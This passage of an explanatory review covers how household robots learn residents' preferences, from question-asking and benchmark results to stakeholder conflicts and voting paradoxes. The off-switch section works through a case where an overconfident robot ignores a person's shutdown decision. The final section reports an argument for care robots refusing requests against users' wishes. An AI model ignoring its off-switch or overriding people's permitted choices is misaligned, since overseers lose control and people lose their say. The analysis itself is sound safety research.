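A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), explains that demonstrations provide a lot of information about the overall behaviour a person wants but are noisy and can miss some aspects of it, while comparisons can target whatever is still uncertain. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that the most efficient way to order data gathering is to collect demonstrations first, then well-chosen comparisons.

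The most efficient order for gathering data may not save a resident much time. Suppose one demonstration cuts 64 theories to eight and saves three comparisons. If each comparison means watching two one-minute clips, she avoids six minutes of watching. But the demonstration takes five minutes, using the earlier figures of three for the chore and two for resetting the room, so she saves only one minute overall.

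A robot can also learn a lot from an answer that makes no difference to what it does. If it can't fold towels, it has no use for knowing whether a resident likes them folded in halves or thirds. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that proposes two possible answers to each question and explains how each would change what the robot does. The system then scores the missing fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot, and multiplies the two scores. It asks about the fact with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero. If someone is drinking from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it, so the robot can later pick the right cup.

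### How much do current systems ask?

Language models tend to guess at people's preferences when they could ask. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a text-based simulation of a home, with eight breakfast tasks and 16 invented people. Each person had about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal poured before the milk, and five or six of them applied to a given breakfast. A language model played the person and answered the questions.

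To teach a model to ask, Patel and colleagues developed Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model that can see the person's preferences chooses an action at each step. If the "student" model would have done something else, it proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. The question goes into the training data if knowing to ask it makes the teacher's action sufficiently more probable:

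P(teacher's action | history, question) − P(teacher's action | history) > threshold

The final stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the student to favour the chosen question or action over its original one. The table shows the results for people who were not in the training data.

| Model | Questions per breakfast | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
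| Reflection-DPO | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Teacher, which can see the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

The model trained with Reflection-DPO asked seven more questions per breakfast than the untrained model and met about half a preference more. If we subtract 0.2 for each question, the extra questions are worthwhile only if meeting a preference is worth about 3, or three times as much as removing an unwanted newspaper. A robot that remembered the answers could use them at many breakfasts, but Patel and colleagues leave that to future work. Their training also didn't penalise questions. The model that always asked wasted some of its questions on things it could have checked, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

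A student model trained only to copy the teacher's actions asked roughly one question and met 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the model that never asked. It may have learned to act as though it already knew people's preferences. Human demonstrations could cause a similar problem, since a resident who demonstrates a chore already knows what she likes and has no reason to ask.

Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, reduces repeated questioning by turning people's answers into a short list of written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It first asks about anything its example tasks leave unclear, then asks again only if its accuracy on the latest batch of decisions falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. It accepts a new rule only if that rule does at least as well on the decisions it has already made. This check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes when a simulated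 user deliberately gave misleading answers.

With simulated users and up to ten questions, CLIPR got 83% of kitchen choices right but only 48% of choices about where household objects belong. Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested it with 30 people aged 18 to 30, asking each up to five opening questions. CLIPR got 84% of familiar kinds of choice right, compared with 70% for a system that asked similar questions but kept the raw conversation instead of writing rules. On less familiar choices, the gap shrank to two percentage points. In a home, CLIPR would take more effort than answering these questions, because the person must also accept or reject each decision for it to measure its accuracy.

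Aliasghari and Nejat's system, PARAssist, mostly observes people instead of asking them questions. It compares the chores a person does alone with those they hand to the robot. If a resident always asks for help with objects above her head, and then says "help me with the laundry", the robot might offer to fetch the shirt from the top of the dryer. In three laundry scenarios, each run ten times on recorded video, at least one of its top two suggestions was suitable in 29 of the 30 trials. The researchers judged suitability themselves and have not yet run a user study. In a separate test with a real robot, members of the research team played a university receptionist, the students and an instructor.

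PARAssist took about a minute to produce its suggestions. A faster setting cut this to 20 to 24 seconds but produced a suitable suggestion in only 25 of the 30 trials. The robot also has to watch the resident and keep a week's record of her activities, so she answers fewer questions but gives up some privacy.

Hu and colleagues studied when a robot should ask questions. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 put away household objects in a laboratory set up as a home, wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. In one round, they chose what to tell the robot. In another, it questioned them afterwards, and in a third, the EgoAsk system questioned them as they worked. They handled five objects per round, and the robot could ask at most three questions about each.

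| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload hardly differed between the three approaches, and there was only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred to answer afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. Some of the disruption came from delays, such as when the robot asked about an object after the person had moved on to the next one. The study measured how the teaching felt to people but did not test whether the robot had learned the right things.

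### Can people see what the robot has learned?

A participant in Hu and colleagues' study complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. Suppose the grandfather says his pill box stays "on the table", meaning the coffee table, and the robot records the dining table. If the robot replies "I'll keep your pill box on the dining table" instead of just "okay", he can correct it at once rather than discover the mistake when the box moves. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot state the object, the fact and any qualification such as "usually", and let people undo the entry.

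People also teach better when the robot tells them what it doesn't know. A resident knows her own habits but not which of them the robot is missing. One participant hadn't thought to mention what different cups were for until the robot asked. Another couldn't tell whether the robot had skipped some facts because it didn't need them or because it had overlooked them. A list of the robot's open questions could have made this clear.

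Written rules are easier to check than a neural network's internal state. In the study of CLIPR, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. PARAssist can explain a suggestion by saying what it saw, such as the user being in the laundry room two minutes ago. The user can then correct a misunderstanding as well as refuse the suggestion. Explanations take time to hear, so they are better suited to facts the robot will use repeatedly than to every small decision.

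### Letting people stop the machine

A person may also need to stop a robot that didn't ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when a machine would have a reason to allow this. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it is unsure of *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If she lets it continue exactly when *U* is positive, waiting is worth

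E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the person prevents the bad outcomes and allows the good ones. If the robot is certain that *U* is positive, it gains nothing by waiting. With the newspaper, waiting is worth *p*, the same as asking a question when asking has no penalty. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about obeying the switch, since the person's decision is evidence about the goal the robot is trying to serve.

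The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, both when the paper should go and when it should stay.

| Robot's *p* | Act at once | Wait, if she is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Once *p* is above about 0.994, a robot that expects her to make these mistakes will estimate that it does better by ignoring the switch. If its estimate is accurate, ignoring the switch is better for her too. But suppose the robot is 99.9% sure when the true figure is 90%. It acts because it expects an average payoff of 0.98, but the true average is −1.10, while waiting would have averaged 0.61.

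An ordinary mistake can make a robot confident in a wrong conclusion. The robot that ignored the effort of climbing stairs became almost certain that a resident wanted her mug on the desk, and more observation only made it more certain. A stop button should therefore cut power to the motors regardless of what the robot has calculated, and designers should limit how certain a robot can become from evidence it may be misreading.

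A button still works only if somebody notices in time. A robot could say "I'm about to recycle these papers" and wait ten seconds. This is less trouble than a question because a resident who agrees needn't reply. Suppose announcing reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05, and residents who want to keep a paper miss the announcement 20% of the time. At *p* = 0.99, announcing is worth 0.90, compared with 0.79 for either asking or acting at once. At *p* = 0.95, announcing is worth 0.70 and asking is worth 0.75. The robot should then ask and wait for an answer, because a resident who says nothing may not have heard an announcement.

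## How well do current models match what a household wants?

A resident who has told a robot which old newspapers to keep won't want to answer the same question every week. The robot has to apply her answer to newspapers it hasn't seen, using a model that its maker trained for thousands of homes. Developers can fit such a model to one household by giving it a few written rules, by storing a fuller profile of what the residents have done, or by training it further on the household's own examples. They can also let residents adjust a setting, such as how hard to press when wiping, while the robot works.

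### From a few examples to a rule

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the rules from a few examples that a person types, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarises these as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet", and uses this summary to place a beige shirt. The robot's vision system also uses the categories in the summary. It classified 95.5% of objects correctly when choosing only among such categories, but 52.3% when choosing among the names of every object in the tests.

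The researchers wrote 96 scenarios as text, each with two to five places to put things, so a random guess would be right 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the scenario.

| What the language model had to go on | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

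Without the summary, the model tended to choose places that were sensible but not the user's.

On a real robot, TidyBot put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the classifier recognised 95.5% of those, and the arm successfully moved 96.2% of the recognised objects. These three rates multiply to 85%, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects. The robot made no mistakes about where a recognised object should go, but the researchers had chosen preferences that could be stated in a sentence or two.

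In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) hired 72 people online to arrange household objects in a pictured fridge, pantry or other piece of furniture. Each person arranged six sets of objects, and the models had to predict one arrangement from the others. A version of TidyBot placed 44% of objects correctly. It was at a disadvantage because it learned from only one earlier arrangement, but a comparison of fridge arrangements also showed that real people were less consistent than written rules and differed more from one another.

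The researchers' own system, ContextSortLM, placed 59% correctly using the same language model. It writes rules for each past arrangement and merges them into a stored profile that can list several acceptable places for the same item. Then it checks what is already on the shelves. If someone has kept peanut butter on two shelves and the bread is now on the lower one, the system can put the jar beside the bread. However, an accidental placement, such as a coffee mug once left in the fridge, can distort the profile.

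These scores may be harsher than a resident's own judgment. When 108 online raters compared four systems' arrangements, they tolerated most variations but objected to irrelevant items in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. Depending on the type of furniture, 38% to 61% of them thought ContextSortLM had matched the person's preferences perfectly. For one type, 27% thought none of the systems had. But the raters judged from a stranger's past arrangements, and some said they couldn't tell what that person wanted.

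Tidying systems usually assume that every object they can move belongs on some shelf. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, let their system, APOLLO, leave an object unplaced. For each person and room, it trains a small model from scratch that can run on an ordinary processor. The model describes each surface as

*v* = *e* + *c* + α*g*

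Each term except α is a list of numbers. *e* describes the surface, *c* is the average of the objects already on it, and *g* summarises the whole room. α ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the rest of the room matters for that surface. The model scores every surface for a given object, along with the option of leaving it unplaced. APOLLO queries a language model only when the scores are too close to decide between, so most decisions, and most information about the household, stay on the robot.

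APOLLO did better than earlier systems based on language models, including on Ramachandruni and Chernova's data, while using a language model much less. But Collin and Ayub had a language model invent 30 users for their own tests. The model left so many objects unplaced that they discarded 60% of those objects at random to balance the data. So the tests can't show how often a real resident would want the robot to leave something alone.

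### Learning a habit by watching

People also have preferences about chores that go beyond where things are kept. *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 290 preferences in 50 simulated scenes. These include small details such as half a cup of water instead of a full one, choices such as keeping fruit in the fridge or on the table, and the order of chores, such as cleaning after cooking. A model usually sees three demonstrations that share a preference but differ in their rooms or objects. It must then identify the preference and plan a new task to suit it.

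The table shows how often two models identified the preference across 5,000 test cases. GPT-4V had to work from video, while GPT-4 received an exact written list of the actions. In the rows without demonstrations, each model received only the sequence it had to classify.

| Model | Choices such as storage | Order of chores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with demonstrations | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4V, without | 29.4% | 0% |
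| GPT-4, with demonstrations | 86.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4, without | 73.9% | 9.4% |

Xu and colleagues give no score for people or for random guessing, so the results without demonstrations are the closest baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-4 learned a lot about the order of chores from the demonstrations, but it got most of the storage choices right without them.

The researchers scored each plan by counting the actions they would have to add, remove or replace to make it correct. For preferences about the order of chores, a correct plan averaged about 36 actions. GPT-4's plans needed about 28 changes when it planned straight from the demonstrations, 16 when it first put the preference into words, and 12 when the researchers gave it the correct preference. As with TidyBot, stating the preference first helped, but GPT-4 had trouble with long plans even when given the correct preference.

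All the models in this test are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test also supplied a written list of actions, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have. A more lasting limitation is that scripts controlled the simulated users, so they always followed their preferences. A real resident who likes to clean up after cooking may still leave the pans when the phone rings.

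### Doing the chore the way someone likes it

A robot can also know a preference and fail to carry it out. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested this by simply telling a simulated robot arm what the person wanted. The instruction might be "put the mug on the table", with one of three kinds of preference added:

- movement, such as keeping away from part of the table
- skill, such as setting the mug down with its handle outward
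- choice of object, such as using a coaster because the user likes to protect the table

The benchmark has 37 such preferences and 312 tasks. Each attempt scores 0 if the robot fails the task. Otherwise, it scores 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, depending on how well the robot satisfied the preference. The researchers tested six robot policies that had no training on preferences.

| Policy | Task done when there is no preference | Movement score | Skill score | Choice score |
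|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 20.7% | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 27.6% | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| UniVLA | 80.8% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 60.0% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

Even the low scores may overstate how well the robots follow preferences. π0.5, the model that cleaned unfamiliar kitchens in its maker's tests, completed every task that came with a skill preference and scored exactly 25%. It would get that score if it earned a quarter of the credit on each task, and Li and colleagues conclude that it was completing the tasks while ignoring the preferences.

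The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfied the preferences, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The overall preference score rose to 82.5% in familiar layouts, but it was only 28.4% with the same tasks and preferences in a new layout. A household might lose much of the benefit of this training by rearranging its kitchen. For a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts gave better results.

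Fine-tuning can also make a robot worse at ordinary tasks. π0.5 completed only 52.3% of them after training on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards. Training on both together raised this to 91.0%, but the movement score was then 66.1%, compared with 85.4% after training on preferences alone. Training on both did raise the score from 42.6% to 70.1% on requests that only implied the preference, for example by saying that guests would use the food immediately instead of telling the robot to hurry.

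The robot had trouble combining preferences and more trouble separating them. After learning two preferences one at a time, it satisfied both together in 25.0% of attempts. The researchers also taught it one preference alone and the same preference combined with a second, but it never satisfied the second when asked for it alone. A robot like this might learn to put mugs down slowly, and to put them down slowly with the handle outward, but be unable to turn the handle outward at normal speed.

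The main point of comparison is how often the same policies succeeded when there was no preference to satisfy. There are no scores for a person steering the arm through the tasks or for random movement. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at an average of 8.35 out of 10, but the preferences weren't their own.

### Adjusting how gently the robot works

A resident shouldn't have to retrain a robot because it scrubs the table too hard. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, gave a policy something like a dial. During training, one network compresses each demonstration into a single number, *z*, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration from *z* and the robot's sensor readings. The training also penalises each pair of demonstrations *i* and *j* by

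(|*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ| − β*d*(*i*, *j*))²

where *d* measures how much the two demonstrations differ and β is a scaling factor. This spaces the demonstrations along the dial in proportion to their differences, so the halfway point should produce a wipe about halfway between the gentlest and the firmest. The researchers label only the two ends. If someone then asks for "slightly more" pressure, a language model moves *z* by 10% to 20% of the range, and for "much more" by 30% to 40%.

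Robledo and colleagues tested their method, TacStyle, on a simulated arm wiping a table and a real arm folding a T-shirt with a person. With labels for only the two extremes, TacStyle came closer to the requested style than policies that took the words directly as input. Those policies needed labels for every style in the training data to do about as well. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, TacStyle kept loosening it, while the alternatives soon settled on one tightness.

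The requests came from a language model, though, and a second copy of the same model interpreted them. The two copies probably agreed more closely about what "moderate pressure" means than a resident and a robot would. The dial also controls only one quality, so it couldn't handle a request to wipe firmly but slowly.

### When two good things conflict

Suppose there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop up the water so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes like this, each with an image, some background and several possible actions. They tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use for planning, most of them small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

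The researchers first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action. They treated the choice as a win over each action the model had rejected, and used the noisy-rational formula to turn these wins into a score for each value. Safety and accommodating people's routines scored high, while privacy and protecting sensitive information scored low in several models.

Next, they told each model which value to put first, sometimes the one it had already favoured in that scene and sometimes a different one. The last column below shows roughly what a model would score if it ignored the instruction and repeated its original choice.

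| Requested value | Ten models | Random choice | Ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default | 65–80% | about 35% | near 100% |
| Different from its default | 13–25% | about 20% | near 0% |

When the instruction went against a model's default, the models chose the right action 19% of the time on average, no better than chance. The instruction had some effect, since models that ignored it completely would have scored close to zero, but they seldom switched to the right action. Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it chose correctly only 16% to 29% of the time. For example, a robot told to put a resident's privacy first might still come in to check on her.

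Fine-tuning raised the score of one of the smallest models from 18% to 78% on conflicting requests in scenes it hadn't seen. But its score on a separate test about written replies rose only from 48% to 54%, so part of the first gain may have come from learning how these particular scenes work.

Language models wrote the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people affected, then used those reactions to decide which value each action served. The researchers checked samples of the text and reviewed the images, but they give no figures for what people would choose in the same scenes. The results therefore show that the models are hard to redirect, but not that their defaults are wrong. For example, a family that worries about the grandfather falling may want safety to come before privacy. The test also concerns conflicts between values in one situation, not disagreements between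 residents.

### How a robot could score well and still annoy people

The tests differ in where the preferences come from and in how much the model has to work out for itself.

| Test | Source of the preferences | How the model learns them |
|---|---|---|
| TidyBot | Rules the researchers chose | A few placements |
| Ramachandruni and Chernova | 72 people arranging pictured objects | Earlier arrangements |
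| Xu and colleagues | A fixed list, acted out by scripts | Usually three demonstrations |
| LIBERO-PeRM | A fixed list | The prompt |
| TacStyle | Requests from a language model | The prompt |
| Robot Values | Scenes from language models | The prompt |

Only one of these tests draws its preferences from the behaviour of real people, and it has the lowest score for placing objects. In the three tests that use a prompt, the robot starts with information that a household robot usually lacks. Li and colleagues state that they left out open-ended preferences, preferences that change, and preferences a robot would have to infer from past interactions. A perfect score on LIBERO-PeRM would show that a robot could keep an old newspaper when told to, but not whether it could discover that a particular resident keeps them.

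Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a robot makes. If a robot puts away 30 objects a day with TidyBot's 91.2% accuracy in text-based tests, it misplaces about 79 a month. Like KnowNo's failure rate, this score gives a misplaced pill box the same weight as a spoon in the wrong half of a drawer. It also doesn't distinguish unrelated mistakes from repeated ones, such as putting the same mug in the wrong cupboard every day after being corrected.

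Small errors add up within a chore, too. Suppose six preferences apply to breakfast and the robot satisfies each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right at only 53% of breakfasts, not counting physical mistakes such as dropping something.

A robot can follow a preference correctly and still be a nuisance. If its profile includes a rule to put every mug on a coaster, it might put the resident's coffee there while she is holding out her hand for it. A program that checks for the coaster would score this as a success.

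### What a trial in real homes would have to record

A trial lasting several months could catch these failures, but only if it recorded more than how often the robot finished its chores. Residents often won't report a mistake and will just move the mug back, so the most useful evidence would be what they do after the robot has finished. Photographs of the same surfaces before a chore, after it and the next morning would show many of these corrections. The researchers would then have to ask residents about a sample of the changes, because somebody may have moved the mug to drink from it.

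The researchers should also record how soon each mistake recurs after a correction, which chores residents stop giving the robot, and how many minutes residents spend teaching it, answering its questions and redoing its work. A robot that saves 30 minutes a day but needs 25 minutes of supervision isn't much help, however accurate it is. Residents may notice some losses late, so the researchers would need to ask every few weeks whether anything had gone missing. They should ask each resident separately, since the person who set up the profile may be the only one satisfied with it.

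Researchers could test whether fitting a robot to a household helps by having it use that household's profile in some weeks and another household's in others, without telling the residents which. The weeks with the other household's profile would provide the chance baseline. For a human baseline, a cleaner who had never met the family could work from the same notes as the robot. If residents corrected the robot at least as often when it used their own profile, it would have learned nothing useful about their home, whatever it scored in simulation.

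The number of homes in the trial would matter more than the number of chores, because 20 homes placing 30 objects a day for 90 days would produce 54,000 placements but describe only 20 households. The trial should also include ordinary disruptions, such as new furniture, a visiting relative or a change in someone's working hours, since π0.5 lost most of what it had learned from training on preferences when the layout changed.

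Such a trial would itself intrude on the people taking part. Photographing a few surfaces at set times would intrude less than filming all day, but the photographs would not show that a resident had started hiding her letters in a drawer before the robot came round.

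## Whose preferences count when several people are affected?

A household robot can do exactly what one person asks and still treat someone else in the home badly. For example, a man may tell the robot to clear the hall table, while the woman he lives with hides her letters before it comes round. She is a stakeholder, meaning someone whose interests the robot's actions affect, and most homes have several.

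| Stakeholder | What they can reasonably ask | What they can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | That the robot does the chores it came to do, and stops when told | What happens to other people's belongings |
| Another adult in the home | An equal say over shared rooms, and control of their own | How everyone else lives |
| A child | Safety, care with things they have made, more say as they grow up | Who gets medicine, alcohol or weapons |
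| A guest | To know what the robot records, including through a remote operator's cameras | How the household runs |
| A carer | The information that the care requires | What a competent adult eats, drinks or spends |
| The manufacturer | That nobody uses the robot to hurt people | Which resident's taste comes first |

The manufacturer's defaults apply whenever nobody in the household has chosen something else. If the set-up screen asks for one owner's name, the company has already decided a good deal about whose wishes count, and a lodger who never sees that screen has no chance to object to that decision.

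### What five groups in a nursing home wanted

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot in a Swiss nursing home. The robot would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, walk with them to the therapy room and chat on the way. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

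In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers first asked what mattered in each of the robot's tasks. They then laid out 14 cards, each defining a value such as privacy or calmness, and asked people to pick the three most important for each task. They also held two 90-minute focus groups, one with staff and a bystander, and another in which residents watched a real robot act out parts of the job. The researchers found 22 values in the transcripts, including eight that weren't on the cards. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality (attention to each person's needs and preferences), trust and safety.

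All five groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person first.

| Question | Residents | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| May a resident walk back from therapy alone? | Some wanted to | Caregivers worried about accidents and about having to search for people |
| What may the robot know for small talk? | Hobbies and former jobs seemed fine | All the relatives disliked giving it information about the family |
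| May it tell staff how a resident is? | One expected it to keep conversations confidential | Caregivers made an exception for physical and mental health |
| How firm should it be? | It should respect their decisions | Two relatives wanted it to show some authority, politely |

Residents also disagreed with each other. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, but another wanted it to wait for permission, so a single setting for all residents would suit only some of them.

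Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that if negotiation fails, the robot should let a resident walk back alone, then notify staff so that they can step in. This fits awkwardly with their proposal that the robot should ask for consent before telling staff that someone feels unwell. If a nurse steps in, the resident doesn't really get to walk alone, as she chose to.

The study covers one robot task in one institution, and how often people mentioned a value is a poor measure of its importance. People mentioned autonomy less often than safety partly because autonomy mattered mainly when someone refused therapy, while safety mattered on every walk. The relatives' answers are probably the most useful for private homes, because relatives wouldn't use the robot themselves but its small talk could still reveal their secrets.

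People who depend on a robot may also care more about controlling it than their caregivers do. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants rated having control over a robot and being able to switch it off for privacy more highly than caregivers did.

### Who may have the gun?

In a 2021 competition at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction, teams had to program a simulated robot that fetches things in a shared home. According to Robohub's *RO-MAN 2021 Roboethics Competition* (2021), the household consists of a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The robot might have to fetch alcohol, the mother's credit card, her confidential work papers or her handgun.

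Seven teams tried, but according to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021), only one submitted a full entry, so its approach never had to beat another. Four graduate students at the University of Toronto designed it and called it Jeeves. Jeeves tries to prevent harm and respect privacy, and it acts as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept herself. It follows five rules:

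1. The owner of an item can have it delivered to anyone in the house, and nobody else can.
2. The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
3. It delivers no alcohol when the mother is out.
4. The person receiving an item must know how to use it without damaging it.
5. The robot refuses if anyone the item could harm is near the person asking.

The boyfriend therefore gets a beer only if the mother orders it for him. The baby gets no chocolate while the dog is in the room, because chocolate is bad for dogs. Only the mother gets her work papers or the gun.

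Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that the judges generally found the design clear and easy to implement, but had objections. They asked whether the robot would still defer to the mother if she had bought it with a long-term girlfriend, and what would happen if she was drunk and made a bad decision. They also asked about a piece of jewellery that the daughter gets for her birthday but could be dangerous for the baby and the dog. One judge, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim, asked whether the daughter should get the gun if an armed thief broke in.

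The rules can conflict even without a thief. The first entitles the mother to her gun, but the fifth, read literally, stops the robot from bringing it while the baby is beside her, even if she is leaving for work. An exception for burglaries would be even harder to apply. The robot would have to rely on a few frightened words from a teenager, who might be wrong or lying, to tell a real break-in from a boyfriend climbing through a window. Calling the police and leaving the gun locked up will sometimes be the wrong decision, but it is safer than an exception that anyone can use by claiming there is a burglar.

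In an online poll of 172 people, about 43% thought Jeeves dealt effectively with the ethical problems, and around 40% were undecided. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. Fewer thought the daughter's or boyfriend's view should count, so some people apparently objected to one person having all the authority but did not want the teenagers to share it.

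### Three residents and one sofa

Jeeves avoids most disagreements by putting one person in charge. That doesn't suit adults with an equal claim to a room, who might expect the robot to follow a majority vote. Suppose a mother, a grandfather and a lodger share a living room, and the sofa can face the window, face the television or stand against the wall. The table shows how much each person likes each position, from 0 to 10.

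| | Window | Television | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Grandfather | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Lodger | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 12 |

The mother and the lodger prefer the window to the television, the mother and the grandfather prefer the television to the wall, and the grandfather and the lodger prefer the wall to the window. Whichever position the robot chooses for the sofa, two of the three residents would vote for a different one, so a robot that obeyed every majority would have to keep moving the sofa indefinitely.

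The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. A household could stop after two votes, but then their order decides the result, and whoever programs that order has more power than any of the voters. If the robot asks about the window and the television first and then puts the winner against the wall position, the wall position wins. If it starts with the television and the wall position, the window wins.

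Other voting methods also have flaws. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet all four of these conditions: it produces a consistent overall ranking, follows any preference that everyone shares, compares two options using only how people rank those two, and gives nobody the power to decide everything alone.

Adding up the scores makes the television the clear winner. It also takes into account that the grandfather cares about the sofa far more than the others do, which the votes don't show. But if the lodger guesses how the robot decides, he can claim that the wall is worth 10 to him, the window 1 and the television 0. The totals are then 17 for the wall, 15 for the television and 7 for the window, so he gets his way by exaggerating.

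A robot could instead estimate the scores from behaviour, which would be harder to fake. But in the noisy-rational formula, the probability of a choice depends only on β × *U*, the person's consistency multiplied by the value of the option. Someone who cares twice as much as another person but chooses half as consistently will behave the same way. Watching people can therefore show which position each prefers, but not who cares most. If the engineer assumes the same β for everyone, the robot will underestimate how much a forgetful grandfather cares, because his lapses will look like indifference.

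None of the sofa's positions harms anyone, so the residents could take turns. People seldom do this because sofas are heavy, but a robot strong enough to move one could turn it towards the television for the grandfather's programme and back towards the window by morning.

### Shoes in the doorway

Suppose that two residents like to leave their shoes by the front door, and a third uses a wheelchair and can't get past them. The vote is two to one for leaving the shoes there, and because the preferences don't form a circle this time, nobody can tell from the vote that something is wrong.

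Adding up the scores works better. If having shoes by the door is worth 1 to each of the two and −10 to the wheelchair user, the total is −8, compared with 0 for putting the shoes on a rack. But if eleven housemates left their shoes there, the total would be 11 − 10 = 1 and the shoes would stay, even though they would block her just as much. The calculation can also fail in a small household. If the wheelchair user has given up going out alone, she may say that the shoes hardly bother her and rate them at −1.5. The total is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the robot leaves the shoes in her way because she no longer expects to get out.

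Letting the robot's buyer decide gives the wheelchair user a clear doorway if she bought the robot, but otherwise she has to hope that the buyer is considerate. Who owns the shoes matters more than who owns the robot. The robot shouldn't throw the shoes away or lend them to a guest without their owner's permission, much as Jeeves lets only the owner of an item send it to somebody else. But the owner isn't entitled to leave the shoes in another person's way.

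A fixed right to a clear path out of the home correctly keeps shoes away from the door, however many people like them there and whether or not the wheelchair user complains. It doesn't help decide where the sofa goes if every position leaves a path. Rights can also conflict, as when the grandfather needs his pill box where he can see it and a visiting toddler needs it out of reach. Somebody also has to choose which rights to include, and if they included a veto over any change to a shared room, the robot could hardly tidy at all.

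These methods work best for different questions. A robot could treat a short list of rights as limits that no vote can override, let people decide about their own belongings, and use scores or turns for the rest. It can also let the household settle a question, since an argument about a sofa, unlike the clashes between values that *RobotValues* tests, involves people who can talk to each other.

### Refusing someone for their own good

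Moving the shoes restricts two people to help a third, so it isn't paternalism under the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, which Liedo (2024) uses in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*. Under that definition, paternalistic interference is justified solely by the welfare, interests or values of the person it restricts. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, add that people may object to the robot's aim or only to its methods. Someone who wants to eat better might welcome a recipe from the robot but object if it took away the biscuits.

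Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, argue that a care robot should sometimes refuse a request. They call this "intelligent disobedience", a term from guide dog training, in which dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. The robot has standing objectives, such as a person's health. It works out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with those objectives. If it does, the robot looks for another way to help, and refuses if it can't find one.

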